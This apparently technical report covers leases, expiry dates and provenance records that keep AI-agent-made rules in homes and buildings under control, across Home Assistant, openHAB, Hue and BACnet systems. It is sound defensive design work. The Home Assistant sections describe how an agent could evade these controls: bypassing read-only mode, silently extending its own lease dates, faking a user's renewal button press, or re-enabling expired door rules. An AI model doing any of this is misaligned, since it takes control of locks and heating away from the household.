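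Matching devices by identifier can fail when the identifiers change. The Shelly update of 11 November mistakenly changed the identifiers of two relay models, and some home systems that relied on them could no longer find the devices. Shelly released a correction two days later. An inventory that used only identifiers would have listed the old relay as missing and a new one in its place, with no owner for any of its rules. In Shelly's example, the hardware address at the end of the identifier stays the same, so matching on the address would have avoided the error.

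Home Assistant Vibecode Agent had two similar faults. Its list could show the same automation twice under different identifiers, which Coolver fixed on 28 January. Until 18 February, the tool also sent some updates with an identifier in the wrong format, so Home Assistant added a new automation and left the old one unchanged. If the user had asked the agent to stop the door rule from working after 8 pm, the old rule could still have opened the door at midnight. Comparing the content of the automations would reveal two rules for the same door and phone.

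A Shelly device stores a revision number for its schedules that goes up with every change, so the platform's nightly check can skip any device whose number is the same as the night before. The platform should treat any difference as a change, including a lower number, because restoring an old backup might also restore an old revision number.

Device history can reveal rules that no list contains. In *Outlet rules not showing up in list, but still work* (tcorriher), a user of Wyze smart-home products reported that a rule had disappeared from the app's list but still turned an outlet on at 5 pm and off at 10 pm, and appeared only in the history. This is one person's report, but checking the history is also useful for finding phone shortcuts and direct links. If a lamp comes on at 5 pm every day and no listed rule explains it, the platform can prompt the household for an explanation.

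### When the lease is central and the rule is local

Suppose the inventory gives the radiator schedules a lease until midnight on 13 December, but the agent left the year and dates out of the schedules, so the platform has to delete them on time. If the family changes the Wi-Fi password on Friday and forgets to update the relay, the deletion can't reach it, and the radiator keeps coming on every evening after the lease expires.

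The platform should record this as "expired, not confirmed stopped" and tell the user, who can turn the radiator off by hand. When the relay reconnects, the platform should try again, and record the rule as stopped only after reading the relay's list and finding the schedules gone. The relay may have deleted a schedule even if its confirmation got lost, so before repeating a deletion, the platform should read the list again and check the schedule's content, in case the same number now belongs to a different schedule. It should delete the "on" schedule first, in case the connection fails between the two deletions.

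A device that enforces its own end date needs a correct clock. According to Shelly, its older devices have no built-in real-time clock and get the time from the internet. In *Offline weekly sheduler for lighbulb/appliances*, a user disconnected a Shelly plug from Wi-Fi and found that its clock kept running until a restart, after which it had no valid time. A test schedule that switched the plug every ten seconds continued anyway. According to a reply in *P100 without connection* (NanoG6, 2023), a TP-Link plug can also run schedules offline but may lose the correct time in a power cut.

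Many devices that lose the time restart at 1 January 1970, and the effect on a lease depends on how the end date is written. A script that checks whether today is before 14 December 2026 would let the rule run for another 56 years. A schedule that requires the year to be 2026 would not run at all. A rule that controls a radiator or unlocks a door is safer if it does not run when the clock is invalid, but a rule that closes a valve during a leak should work whatever the clock shows.

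Expiry should not depend on one event either. An agent might create a timer to delete the radiator schedules at midnight on Sunday. *About timers failure*, a help page for eWeLink devices, explains that if the power is out when a timer is due, the device does not run it later. A brief power cut at midnight would then leave the schedules in place. If the relay instead checks the end date each time a schedule is due, it can miss one check and still catch the expiry at the next.

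Checking a hub's restored rules against a separate log prevents old permissions from returning, but a device can have backups that the hub has no record of. Restoring a Shelly backup wipes the device's storage and brings back the saved setup, presumably including its schedules. Even a factory reset may not remove the schedules, because an owner can save the current setup as the default that Shelly devices apply after a reset. If someone saved the setup this way during the mother's visit, a reset in March could bring back the radiator schedules. On most models, holding the button for 30 seconds also clears the saved default.

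Agents can restore old rules too. Home Assistant Vibecode Agent saves a copy of the automations after each operation, and returning to an earlier version applies the copies from that version to the live system. The inventory should keep entries for rules that have ended, so that the platform can match a restored rule to its old entry instead of asking the family to identify its owner.

### Three ways to keep rules under control

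*Storing the end date beside the rule* is the only one of these methods that can stop a rule on a device that has lost contact. Shelly's year field does this well for schedules. Shelly's actions can have conditions that read the device's status, which includes the time, so they could in principle test the date. Direct links between switches and lamps cannot store an end date.

If a rule has no suitable field for an end date, the agent can store the date separately. A Shelly device can store 50 notes of up to 253 characters each, according to Shelly's *KVS*. That is enough for an end date and an owner, but not for a full provenance tag. Home Assistant's *Get Shelly KVS value* describes how a hub can read the notes. The device does not check them before it runs a schedule, so a script or the hub has to enforce the date. Firmware up to version 2.0.0 silently deleted any note with a dot in its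 name, such as "schedule.3", when the device restarted.

A local expiry date makes renewal harder, because someone has to change it on the device. If the mother stays until Wednesday and the relay is offline, her radiator stops on Sunday. An agent with full access to the relay could also change the date.

*Sending all new rules through one gateway* solves that problem. The gateway is a program that holds the passwords for every rule store, and agents have to ask it to create a rule. It can't save an inventory entry and a rule on a distant device in a single step, so it should first add an entry marked "pending", then store the rule, read it back from the device and mark the entry active. If the gateway crashes halfway, the inventory may list a rule that doesn't exist, which the next reconciliation will correct. If it stored the rule first, a crash could leave a working rule that the inventory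 doesn't list.

HearthNet does this for single commands, since its agents need a lease from the root agent before they can change a device. In their tests, Zhan and colleagues found all 153 events in the shared record. But people will keep using the device makers' apps, which bypass the gateway. A gateway also needs software for each kind of device. HearthNet's phone agent avoids this for apps that have no programming interface by tapping the screen as a person would. A gateway could read an app's list of rules in the same way, but it could miss a rule if it misread a screen.

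*Forbidding agents to write to stores whose contents nobody can list* is the simplest option. The agent could put the door rule on the hub but not in a phone shortcut, and could use a Shelly schedule but not a script with private data. The household loses some convenience and sometimes reliability. For example, a thermostat whose schedule nobody can list may be the only device that keeps the heating running during an internet failure. An exception for such a thermostat is reasonable if a person enters the rule in the inventory by hand.

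A household with one agent should probably start with this ban and put an end date in every rule that runs on a device. A gateway takes more work to set up and maintain, so it makes more sense in an office building or a home where several agents create rules.

All three methods can still miss rules that people make themselves. If the user's partner has a shortcut on their own phone that unlocks the side door when they get home, neither the hub nor the agent can read it. The lock's history will show the door unlocking at about six every evening, but the inventory will include the reason only if the partner adds it.

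## What home automation platforms support today

As of December 2026, none of the main home platforms has a built-in lease for automations, and none regularly asks a person whether to keep an automation. Some record part of an automation's origin or let it stop on a set date, and a Home Assistant user can build a rough lease from existing features.

The comparison below puts the same six questions to each platform, using the side-door rule as the example:

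1. **Creator:** does the platform record which person, app or agent made the rule?
2. **Request:** does it keep the message about the mother's visit?
3. **End date:** can the rule stop working after 13 December without anyone's help?
4. **Re-approval:** does the platform ask a person whether to keep the rule?
5. **Listing:** can a program get a list of all the rules?
6. **Separate permission:** can the owner let an agent create rules but not extend them?

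| Platform | Creator | Request | End date | Re-approval | Listing | Separate permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant | No, only the time | Free text only | Yes, as a condition | No | Yes | No |
| openHAB | A tag for agent-made rules, which agents can edit | Free text only | Yes for one-time rules; others need a second rule | No | Yes | No |
| Philips Hue, older interface | Yes, the app | No | One-time schedules only | No | Yes | No |
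| Philips Hue, newer interface | No | No | No general field | No | Yes | No |
| SmartThings | The home and the time, not the person | No | Yes, as a condition | No | Yes, except routines made in the app | No |
| Google Home | Apparently the app | Not documented | One-time rules delete themselves | No | Yes, for agents using Home MCP | No |
| Alexa | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | No | Only in Amazon's own app | No |
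| Apple Home | No | No | One-time rules | No | Yes, for apps with permission | No |

### Why a device acted

Home Assistant's Activity page used to show that a door had unlocked but not why, so the user had to guess which automation was responsible and search its trace. *2026.9*, the September release notes (Frenck, 2026), describes a new view that opens when the user selects an entry. It first shows the cause, which may be a person, a schedule, a change in another device, an integration (the software that connects a product or service) or a restart. It then lists any automations or scripts involved, followed by the change itself.

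According to Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the project's announcements, the November release added a "Triggered by" filter and an Action history page. The filter can show only what people did, what automations and scripts did, or what integrations did. The page lists every action called in Home Assistant, such as "unlock" or "set temperature", with its target, cause and time. The details include the user account and the data sent.

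These are all run-time traces. They show which rule opened the door, but not who wrote the rule. If the agent wrote one unlocking rule and the user wrote another, the filter puts both under automations.

The filter may also put the agent's direct commands in the wrong category. Home Assistant counts an account as an integration if it doesn't belong to a person. But a user who follows the instructions for ha-mcp, the most capable way to connect an agent, creates the agent's account with "Add person", so the agent's commands would presumably appear among the family's, although under the agent's own name.

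Most of this evidence also disappears quickly. By default, Home Assistant keeps detailed history for ten days, so the record of the mother's last arrival on 13 December would be gone by Christmas. But it keeps the last five traces of each automation until newer runs replace them, so a user who found the door rule in February could still see that it last ran in December. Each trace includes the rule's text at the time of the run, which would show whether anyone had changed it since.

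### Who created the automation

No Home Assistant release from September to December 2026 appears to store who created an automation. An automation's stored definition has a name, a description, triggers, conditions, actions and a mode, which determines what happens if the automation fires again while it is still running. It has no field for an author or a request.

The time of creation is easier to find because Home Assistant normally uses the current time, in milliseconds since 1970, as the ID of a new rule saved in the visual editor. A rule with the ID 1796636520000 dates from 09:42 UTC on 7 December 2026. The forum user could have learned from the ID when their mysterious automation was created, but not who created it.

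The ID is weaker evidence when an agent made the rule. According to Glama, a directory of MCP servers, programs can read, write and delete automations at the same internal address the editor uses. The ID is part of that address, so the program that saves the rule chooses it. An agent could pick any number, or might well pick a readable name like "side_door_mother" with no date in it.

Action history might provide a further clue. Home Assistant does not treat saving an automation as an action, but it does treat the reload that follows as one. An entry for a reload at 09:42 would show when someone saved the automation, but not necessarily whose account they used.

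### Home Assistant's own AI tools

Since the October release, users have been able to switch on Home Assistant's built-in MCP server with one click, according to Clubic's *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison à ChatGPT* (2026).

The server groups its tools into sets. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes one, Device control, which can do what the platform's voice assistant can do, but only with devices the user has made available to it. Another set, called Home Assistant, can read every device's state, the logs and the history, and can perform any action, but requires an administrator's account.

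An action in Home Assistant is a command such as unlocking a door or switching off an existing automation, so "any action" does not include writing automations. A new automation goes through the editor's internal address instead. The December release let AI assistants do more. Releasebot lists adding integrations and helpers (stored values, such as a date or an on/off switch, that automations can read) and organising rooms, devices and labels. For automations, scripts and scenes, the notes list only the ability to "understand" them.

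So in December the built-in server can apparently read automations but not create them. The comparison table in homeassistant-ai's *HA-MCP*, the latest description of the rival server, is consistent with this. The table is not entirely reliable, because it also lists the built-in server as limited to devices the user has made available and unable to read logs, which Home Assistant's own documentation contradicts.

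An agent on the built-in server can still interfere with a lease. Switching an automation on is an action, so the agent could turn the door rule back on after the user or the platform had disabled it on Sunday night. The agent may also gain tools that nobody chose to give it, because the server's main address by default offers every set of tools, including sets that integrations add later. If one of those could write automations, an agent that the user connected in November would gain that ability too. To avoid this, the user can turn off "Expose all AI tools" and choose the sets individually.

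Home Assistant offers a read-only option, but only for the main address. Each set of tools also has its own address, which Home Assistant states is never read-only. An agent with an administrator's login could presumably use one of these instead. The option protects well against a well-behaved agent's mistakes, but an agent could deliberately bypass it.

### ha-mcp

To have an agent create the two guest-room rules today, a Home Assistant user would probably use ha-mcp, a community-made server with 87 tools. It can read, write and delete automations, examine their traces, and manage helpers and labels. Users can install it from the Marketplace, a store for community software, which became part of Home Assistant in November. The Home Assistant project does not test or audit the software in the Marketplace.

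During setup, the user chooses which administrator account the server will use. A separate account lists the agent's changes under their own name and can be restricted to the home network. If the server uses the user's own account instead, anyone who steals its token can use it from anywhere. Since December, Home Assistant also shows when each long-lived access token was last used. A user could notice that the agent's token had been idle since the visit and delete it, but the door rule would keep working.

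ha-mcp has four safeguards that bear on leases:

- **Read Only Mode** hides the tools that make changes and rejects calls to them. Adding `/readonly` to the server's address does the same for one connection. homeassistant-ai warns that this is not a separate permission, because the same credentials still work at the normal address.
- **Tool switches** let the user turn individual tools off.
- **Approval policies** make a tool wait for the user's approval. homeassistant-ai added them in version 7.6.0 in May 2026, together with automatic backups.
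- **Edit backups** save a copy of a rule or other item before the agent changes or deletes it.

The backups give each rule a partial history. If the agent removes the date condition from the door rule, the owner can still see it in the earlier version. The server also returns a short code with each automation that changes only when the rule changes. An owner could save this code with an approval and use it as a content hash. Neither feature records what the user asked for.

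Creating a rule is hard to separate from extending it, because one tool, `ha_config_set_automation`, creates rules, edits them, and switches them on and off. The server's optional search mode divides tools into reading, writing and deleting so that an AI app can treat each group differently, but creating a rule and changing its end date both count as writing.

The approval policies might come closer, since they can check the details of a call. An agent has to identify an existing automation to edit it, so the owner could perhaps require approval for calls that include an identifier and let the agent create new rules freely. An agent could still write a new copy of the door rule with a later date. It could also switch an expired rule back on with the server's general-purpose tool for actions, so that tool needs a policy too. The name of another of the 87 tools, `ha_manage_security_policy`,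 suggests that an agent might be able to change the approval rules, and a cautious owner would turn it off.

If the owner requires approval for every call to the automation tool, the agent cannot create or extend a rule alone. This is safer, and the extra prompts would not be much of a burden in a home that gets a few new rules a month. But the owner is prompted only when a rule is created or changed, so a rule that has not changed since December would not trigger a prompt in February.

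### openHAB

openHAB, another open-source platform that people run on their own hardware, is the only one in the table that labels rules as an agent's work. openHAB's official MCP server can list the rules that the assistant created by searching for the tag "MCP", so a user can tell it to "delete the rules you created earlier". The tag does not identify the assistant or the person who asked. The assistant can also edit tags, so this one is weak evidence.

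openHAB deletes a rule set for one particular time, such as turning on the office light at 7 pm tonight, after it has run. A repeating rule has no end date. Its conditions can test the state of a device, the time of day, the day of the week or whether it is a holiday, but checking for an ordinary date such as 13 December requires a script. To allow scripts, the owner has to turn on a setting that also lets the assistant run system commands.

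A second rule can supply the missing end date, because openHAB rules can switch other rules on and off:

1. The agent creates the door rule.
2. It creates another rule that will run once, at 00:00 on 14 December, and disable the door rule.
3. At midnight the second rule runs and openHAB deletes it. The door rule stays in the list, disabled, with its tag.

This is a reasonable lease for an afternoon's work, but it has two weak points. If the agent crashes after the first step, the door rule will have no expiry. The agent can prevent this by keeping the door rule disabled until it has created the expiry rule. Expiry also depends on a single event, so if openHAB is off at midnight, the door rule may remain in place. A backup expiry rule set for a later time would help.

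openHAB does not ask anyone to re-approve a rule, but it has the parts for a prompt. A rule can send a notification to a named user with up to three buttons, as long as the household uses the platform's cloud service. The agent could write a rule that asks on Saturday whether the mother is still leaving on Sunday, with further rules to act on the answer.

The server has separate tools for creating rules, editing them, and enabling or deleting them. Some AI apps let the user block individual tools. Blocking all but the creation tool does not stop an agent from re-enabling the expired door rule, because the agent can create a new rule that switches it back on.

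openHAB already applies something very like a lease to a less important setting. When the assistant makes the system log more detailed to investigate a fault, the log returns to its earlier level after 30 minutes, so that nobody accidentally leaves it on overnight. The assistant can ask for a different period or, by entering zero, for a permanent change. Repeating rules could work the same way, with a default term and an explicit choice to do without one, except that a person and not the assistant should be the one to choose "permanent".

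### What Philips Hue recorded and then dropped

Philips Hue's lighting bridge keeps better records in its older programming interface than in its newer one. In the older interface, each rule has an owner, a creation time and a status that shows whether it is enabled. Each rule also records when it last ran and how many times it has run.

The owner is the key that the bridge gave to an app when someone first connected the two. The bridge fills in this field itself, so the app cannot enter a different owner. A separate list on the bridge matches each key to a name the app chose, which often includes the phone's name. If an agent had its own key, a user could pick out every lighting rule it had made.

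The owner field can identify only the last program in the chain, and it does not record which person wanted the rule. If the agent works through Home Assistant, and Home Assistant stores the rule on the bridge, the owner is Home Assistant's key.

The older interface also handles one kind of expiry. A schedule that runs once, such as "turn on the hall light at 6 pm on 7 December", has an `autodelete` setting. It is on by default, so the bridge deletes the schedule once its time has passed. If the app turns `autodelete` off, the bridge disables the schedule instead of deleting it. A schedule that repeats every weekday continues.

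In the newer interface, most automations are "behaviour instances". Each has a name, its settings, an on/off switch and a status such as running or disabled. The newer interface kept the status from the older one, but it has no equivalent of the owner, the creation time or `autodelete`. The older design shows that even a small, cheap device can record who made each rule and when, so storage space is not a good reason for other platforms to omit this information.

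### SmartThings, Google Home, Alexa and Apple Home

SmartThings records when a rule made through its API was created and last changed. Each rule also has an owner, but this is usually the home (which SmartThings calls a location) rather than a person. A separate creator field has only a few fixed values that identify a SmartThings system, so it would not distinguish HouseHelper from any other agent. Rules can compare dates, so an agent could add the condition "until 13 December". However, the same permission covers creating and changing rules, which means an agent that can add the condition can also remove it.

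Google limits each outside app to a list of that app's own automations, so it must store more about a rule's origin than it shows. The Google Home app could show this information next to each rule. An agent on Home MCP that can update a rule can also remove any limits on that rule, even if a person made the rule by hand.

Amazon lets companies offer triggers and actions for Alexa routines, but it appears to have no public interface that lists all the routines in a household. Someone would have to compile an inventory by hand from the Alexa app. This makes Alexa a poor place for an agent to store the door rule, even if Alexa+ could create it from the same sentence.

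Apple Home is more open to other software. An app with the user's permission can list the home's automations and see whether each is enabled and when it last ran. It can also set an automation to run only once, or give it an end event, such as ten minutes passing, after which Apple Home undoes what the automation did. That solves part of the fallback problem for a lamp or a fan, because the device returns to its earlier state without a second automation. But the end event only ends the effect of one run, and the automation stays active for the next. Permission is a single switch for each app, so an app that can read automations can also change them.

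### Building a lease in Home Assistant

Home Assistant users don't need to wait for a new release, because labels, helpers and ordinary automations are enough for a basic lease. For the side door, it would work like this:

1. **Label the rule.** The agent creates the automation `side_door_mother`, gives it the label "Lease" and copies the user's request into the description.
2. **Store the end date.** The agent creates a date helper called `lease_side_door_mother` and sets it to 13 December 2026.
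3. **Check the date at every arrival.** The agent adds a condition to the rule, so that the door opens only if today is no later than the date in the helper.
4. **Sweep every night.** The user sets up one more automation, which runs a minute after midnight and whenever Home Assistant starts. It goes through all the rules with the "Lease" label, finds the date helper for each, and disables every rule whose date has passed.
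5. **Put the device in its fallback state.** For each rule it disables, the sweep runs a short script. The one for the side door locks it once the sensor shows that it is closed, and the one for the guest room returns the thermostat to its schedule.
6. **Tell the user.** The sweep sends a notification with the name of the rule and a button to restore it.

The household needs both the condition and the sweep. The condition keeps the door shut if the mother's phone arrives at 30 seconds past midnight, before the sweep has run, and it still works if someone accidentally breaks the sweep. But without the sweep, a rule that fails its condition would still look active in the list, and the thermostat would stay at 22 °C.

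Running the sweep at startup makes up for a night when the hub was off. It also catches automations set to turn on each time Home Assistant starts. Without the startup run, a restart on Tuesday could re-enable an automation that expired on Sunday.

If the agent did not create the helper, Home Assistant returns the word "unknown" instead of a date. A simple sweep that compares the expiry date with the current date as text would never expire the rule, because letters sort after digits and "unknown" would count as later than any date. The sweep should disable any unlocking rule that lacks a valid date, and warn the user about any protective rule that lacks one.

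For renewals, another automation can send a notification three days before the date in the helper, with buttons such as "End it now" and "Keep for three days". On an iPhone, a button can require the user to unlock the phone. If the user keeps the rule, the automation postpones the date. The heating and door rules could share one prompt if their helpers had the same prefix, such as `lease_visit`.

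An agent won't follow this scheme unless someone tells it to. homeassistant-ai warns that agents without guidance tend to choose the wrong kind of helper or write automations that are hard to maintain, and it provides instructions on good practice for agents to read. A user could add instructions telling the agent to give every new rule the label and a date helper, include the request in the rule's description, and ask for an end date if the user didn't mention one.

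### Where the homemade lease falls short

The largest gap is that the agent can change the expiry date. ha-mcp can edit helpers, and an agent on Home Assistant's built-in server can also change the date because setting a date helper is an ordinary action. Home Assistant has no permission that lets an agent create a helper but not change it later.

An agent could also fake the user's answer to a renewal prompt. When someone presses a button in a notification, Home Assistant receives the press as an event, a short internal message that automations can respond to. One of ha-mcp's tools sends events, and homeassistant-ai describes it as a way to trigger automations that are waiting for one. If an agent used it to send the same event as the "Keep" button, the renewal automation would postpone the expiry date without the user having touched the phone.

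Home Assistant attaches a user account to such events, so a partial remedy is to have the renewal automation ignore any event that did not come from the user's own account. This works only if the agent has a separate account. Even then, the agent is an administrator and could edit the renewal automation, the sweep or the date.

Approval policies in ha-mcp can close most of these routes. To protect the door rule's lease, they have to cover the tools for automations, helpers, labels, events and general actions, as well as those for restoring backups and editing files. If the owner misses one, the agent can use it to get around the policies on the others. The policies apply only to ha-mcp, so if the same agent is connected to the built-in server, the owner has to restrict it there as well.

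The sweep also misses any rule that the agent fails to label. To fix this, the test could be reversed so that the user labels trusted rules "Permanent" and the sweep treats all others as temporary. A rule the user forgot to label would then stop too early instead of never stopping, but that could disable the rule that closes the water valve. The sweep can't check only agent-made rules, because Home Assistant doesn't record which rules agents made. A sensible compromise is to disable unlabelled rules that open doors and only report the others.

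If the agent changes a date, the user might find out. Action history should show when HouseHelper's account set `lease_side_door_mother` to a new value. It might not show an edit to the rule itself, such as the removal of the date condition, because saving an automation isn't an action. A nightly comparison of each rule's text with a saved copy would detect such an edit.

Restoring a backup can reinstate a lease that was ended early, because it restores the rule with its original expiry date, and the sweep does not act on the rule until then. The sweep also has no effect on rules outside Home Assistant, such as a schedule on the Hue bridge or in the lock maker's cloud.

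The homemade lease is worth setting up in a household with a few agent-made rules and an agent that makes honest mistakes, because the main risk there is forgotten rules, which the sweep deals with. But an agent that has followed a planted instruction could extend the lease in several ways, so the side door needs more protection than the heating. The simplest protection is to keep the lock out of the agent's reach and have the user create the door rule by hand, including the date condition. In Home Assistant, this means connecting the agent only through the Device control address, using a non-administrator account, and not making the lock available to it. The agent then can't write the heating rule either, so the user has to choose between letting it maintain the home and preventing it from opening the door.

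## What building automation systems support today

Commercial building systems are better than home systems at ending temporary commands. Many can release an override after a set time, and some require a duration for every override. Their records are less useful as provenance tags because they mostly identify machines, so an engineer can often find out which server switched on a fan but not who wanted it on.

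A building automation system usually has three layers. Field controllers run the individual fans, dampers and doors. A supervisory server connects them, holds many of the schedules, and collects logs and alarms. Operators use the third layer, the workstation, which is often a web browser logged in to the server. BACnet is the common protocol that lets devices from different makers exchange readings and commands. *IoT-Driven Building Energy Management Systems (BEMS) for Net Zero Energy Buildings* (2026) lists heating and ventilation, lighting, access control and fire safety among the systems BACnet connects. BACnet describes everything a device offers, such as a fan output or a schedule, as an "object" with "properties" like its current value.

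An AI agent will probably connect to the server, since that gives it access to the whole building. The controllers then receive the agent's commands from the server and can't distinguish them from anyone else's.

### The source of a command

BACnet has had optional "value source" properties since December 2014, according to ASHRAE SSPC 135, the committee that maintains the standard. A controller with these properties records the source of the latest command at each priority level and can also record when the command arrived.

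The recorded source of a command is a device, or an object inside a device, such as a schedule. BACnet Testing Laboratories' *Addendum fix1 to BTL Test Package 26.0* (2025) describes certification tests for this. In one test, a device commands an object and a second device then tries to change the recorded source, which the controller must refuse to do. The device that sent the command may later identify which of its own objects was responsible. A server could use this to trace a running fan to a particular schedule, much as Home Assistant's new view traces an unlocked door to an automation.

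The value source properties have no place to record a person or a request. Each new command at a priority level also replaces the previous record at that level. Once nothing is commanding the fan and it has returned to its default, its current source reads "None", according to an official interpretation from ASHRAE (2024), the engineering society that publishes BACnet. The record for the individual priority level still shows which device released the fan, but only until the next command at that level.

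### Audit records and tags

The audit objects that ASHRAE approved in June 2018 keep a longer history. An Audit Reporter sends a notice of each change, and an Audit Log stores the notices. They can record the creation of a schedule as well as the commands it later sends, which brings them closer to a provenance tag than the value source properties. ASHRAE's *Proposed Addendum cx to Standard 135-2024, BACnet* (2026) applies this auditing to a proposed object that sends commands to groups of devices. If the object has a fixed list of operations to report, the list must include writing, creating and deleting, but not reading.

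BACnet's format for audit notices also has optional fields for a user number and a comment. A server could therefore send "events office, ventilation until 21:00" along with an agent's change. The controller can't check either field, so both are only as reliable as the server.

Audit reporting is optional too, and nobody seems to have published a count of products that support it. Certification tests have existed for years, as BACnet Testing Laboratories' *BTL Interim Tests for BTL Test Package 18.1* (2022) shows, but that doesn't mean many products have passed them. Chipkin, which sells software that manufacturers build into BACnet devices, lists the capture of filled-in audit records as "a roadmap item" in *What the Audit Log Object Is* and lists forwarding them the same way in *What the Audit Reporter Object Is*. One supplier is weak evidence about a whole market, but a building owner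 should check a product's conformance statement before relying on its audit log.

Support for the value source properties seems to have spread further. For example, Elipse Software's *timeValue.valueSourceArray* explains how the company's software can read the source recorded at each of the 16 priority levels.

Since 2016, BACnet objects have also been able to carry tags, each with a name and an optional value. An agent could tag a schedule with the requester, the end date and a reference to the original message. ASHRAE recommends that manufacturers let people fill in tags after installation. However, an agent with write access could change its own tags.

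### Schedules and timers that end

According to bac-py's *Control and Scheduling*, a BACnet schedule includes a weekly schedule, exceptions for particular days, and an effective period, which is the range of dates in which the schedule applies. The effective period is the closest thing in BACnet to an end date on a rule. Every schedule has one, but it can be open-ended, so an agent that doesn't set it creates a permanent schedule.

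The period also applies to the whole schedule. This suits a summer timetable, but for a single evening an agent would have to create a separate schedule. An exception needs only one entry in the existing schedule. An engineer should also check what happens to the last command when the period ends. If the schedule's final entry was "on", that command might stay in the fan's priority slot, so the final entry should release it.

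For shorter periods, BACnet has a Timer object, which ASHRAE approved at the same time as the value source properties. Chipkin's *What the Timer Object Is* gives the example of a tenant who presses a button to keep part of an office in its occupied mode. The Timer holds that mode for a set period, then releases it. If the Timer is in the field controller, this works even when the server has failed. But anyone who can restart the Timer can extend the period, and pressing the button again proves only that somebody was there.

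Some controllers use a stricter scheme, similar to the leases on file copies. Schneider Electric describes a ventilation damper controller that clears a certain override after 10 to 15 minutes unless a person or tool reapplies it every few minutes. Engineers use this override to hold a damper open or closed while they measure airflow. Schneider added the time limit in case someone disconnects the measuring tool or forgets to release the damper.

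### Overrides in Niagara and other platforms

Niagara is a supervisory platform that several manufacturers sell under their own names. According to Schneider Electric, operators of I/A Series G3, a Niagara-based product, have the option by default to make an override permanent. Since version 3.4.51, engineers have been able to limit how long overrides last across the whole system by adding a setting called `maxOverrideDuration`. If the setting is missing or zero, permanent overrides remain available, so a building may have had this control for years without using it.

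Niagara also gives each user an account with its own permissions and keeps an audit history of who changed what, including the old and new values. An agent would appear in this history under its own name only if it had its own account.

Other platforms vary in whether overrides expire. *Setting timed overrides*, the help page for one building's web portal, says that operators must choose a duration and must belong to a group with permission to override. This applies only to objects that hold stored values, so an agent might still be able to command a fan directly without a time limit. Trane's *Advance Overrides* explains that some overrides on its systems last until another user changes them, while others end at a set time. Trane's *Override Details* describes a screen that shows each override's creation time, value and priority, and in some cases the time left. An operator could use this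 screen to look for old overrides, but it would not show schedules.

A limit on how long overrides last does not apply to schedule changes. If an agent changes the weekly schedule so that a fan runs until 21:00 every Monday, `maxOverrideDuration` does not end that change. Building managers who want agents' changes to expire need an expiry for schedule changes as well as overrides.

### Permissions for devices

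Until recently, every device on a secure BACnet network had equal authority. ASHRAE (2024) changed this with an addendum that lets a controller allow or refuse an operation depending on which device requests it. ASHRAE SSPC 135's *Addendum 135-2020cp Now Published* (2024) describes the aim as more precise roles in communication between machines.

Under one of the two methods in the addendum, a device gets a signed token from an authorization server and presents it with each protected command. The token specifies which device may use it, on which targets and for which operations, and optionally a start and end time. The target checks the signature, any time limits and the sender's identity before it acts. ASHRAE mentions temporary access for a technician as a good use, and an agent's access could work the same way.

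Among the standard permissions, "adjust" covers changing setpoints, "control" covers ordinary commands, and "override" covers commands at priorities high enough to block normal control. A device needs "config" to change programming or add objects. An agent that only responds to temperature complaints could have just the "adjust" permission.

As with other temporary access for agents, an expired token does not undo earlier commands, so a fan the agent switched on keeps running. The same permission, "config", also appears to cover both creating a schedule and extending it, as a single permission does on most home platforms. A manufacturer may define extra permissions, so it could add one for renewals, but other manufacturers' devices would not recognise it.

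In this scheme a device's identity is its BACnet device number, which stays the same when someone replaces the device. An agent that sends commands through the supervisory server uses the server's number, so it has all the server's permissions. If the agent had its own number, it could do only what its own policy allows, even if hijacked. In a similar example from ASHRAE, a compromised airflow controller could send false readings to its air-handling unit but could not issue commands as if it were the operator's workstation.

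### AI agents that change setpoints and schedules

Recent research on AI agents in buildings has focused on what the agents can do and on keeping each action within safe limits. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) describes agents that respond to a complaint like "It feels stuffy in the room" by changing the airflow or setpoint. Someone who makes such a complaint may never learn that a setting has changed, let alone remember to change it back.

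The most careful technical design among these papers is in *Narrow and Deep* (2026). The agent in that work can change setpoints in a plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. All its commands go through one piece of code, which makes four checks:

1. Is this setpoint on the list that the agent may change?
2. Is the new value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed anything in the plant recently?
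4. Does the change respect the limits on the size of each step, on the total change per hour and overall, and on the waiting time between changes?

The code then writes the value, reads it back, and records the command whether or not it went through. The third check could have stopped the guest-room heating rule from overriding a person. In the plant, people can change setpoints in either the supervisory software or a web page, so the check has to cover both. None of the four checks limits how long a change lasts, so a setpoint that passes them all can still be in force months later.

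Agents may also learn to use tools that cannot set an end date. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) includes a training example in which a user asks for weekday and weekend temperatures on an office thermostat. The correct answer is a single call with the thermostat's identifier and 14 entries, two for each day of the week. This is faithful to the request, which did not mention an end date, but if the user had added "until the end of January", the tool would have had no field for it. An automatic check passed 331 of the 350 examples generated in this set, but it tested whether a call had the right format, so it would not have counted a missing end date as an error.

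Some projects already identify each agent individually. *OptAgent* (2026) gives each of its 11 specialist agents a configuration file with an identifier, a role and a list of the MCP tools it may call. These details would fill in the agent field of a provenance tag, although the file describes the agent in general and not any individual request.

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), proposes four minimum protections for any near-term use of these models: reliance on trusted documents, human review before any safety-related action, a fallback controller that does not depend on the model, and a log of prompts and outputs. The log would preserve the request, which BACnet does not. The list should also include an end date, because human review at the start can't detect that an event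 has since finished.

Operators may also need to stop an agent quickly. VOLTTRON, an open-source platform for building-control software, lets every user write to devices by default. According to VOLTTRON's *Driver Override Specification*, an administrator can lock write access to one air-handling unit or to a whole building, for a set time or indefinitely. An indefinite lock is easy to forget, so a set time is usually better.

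### An evening event in the meeting room

On Monday 7 December an events coordinator writes to the building's agent: "We have 60 guests in the meeting room until nine tonight. Please keep the ventilation on and the lobby door unlocked." The room's field controller stores the normal schedule, which turns the fan on at 07:00 and off at 18:00. The agent has its own account on the supervisory server.

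The agent could run the fan in three ways. If it sends "on" at priority level 10, the fan runs until something releases that command. If it starts a nine-hour Timer at noon, the Timer releases the fan at 21:00. It could also add an exception to the schedule for 7 December, with "on" at 18:00 and an empty value at 21:00, when the weekly hours apply again.

The exception is the best choice for a planned event. Operators can see it in advance, and the controller can end it even if the server or the agent has stopped working. The agent has to include the year in the date, because BACnet allows dates without one and the fan would otherwise run late every 7 December. The table shows what each layer would record.

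| Layer | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own log | The coordinator's message and the agent's tool call | Whether the fan actually ran |
| Supervisory server | The agent's account changed the schedule at 12:02 | The coordinator and the message |
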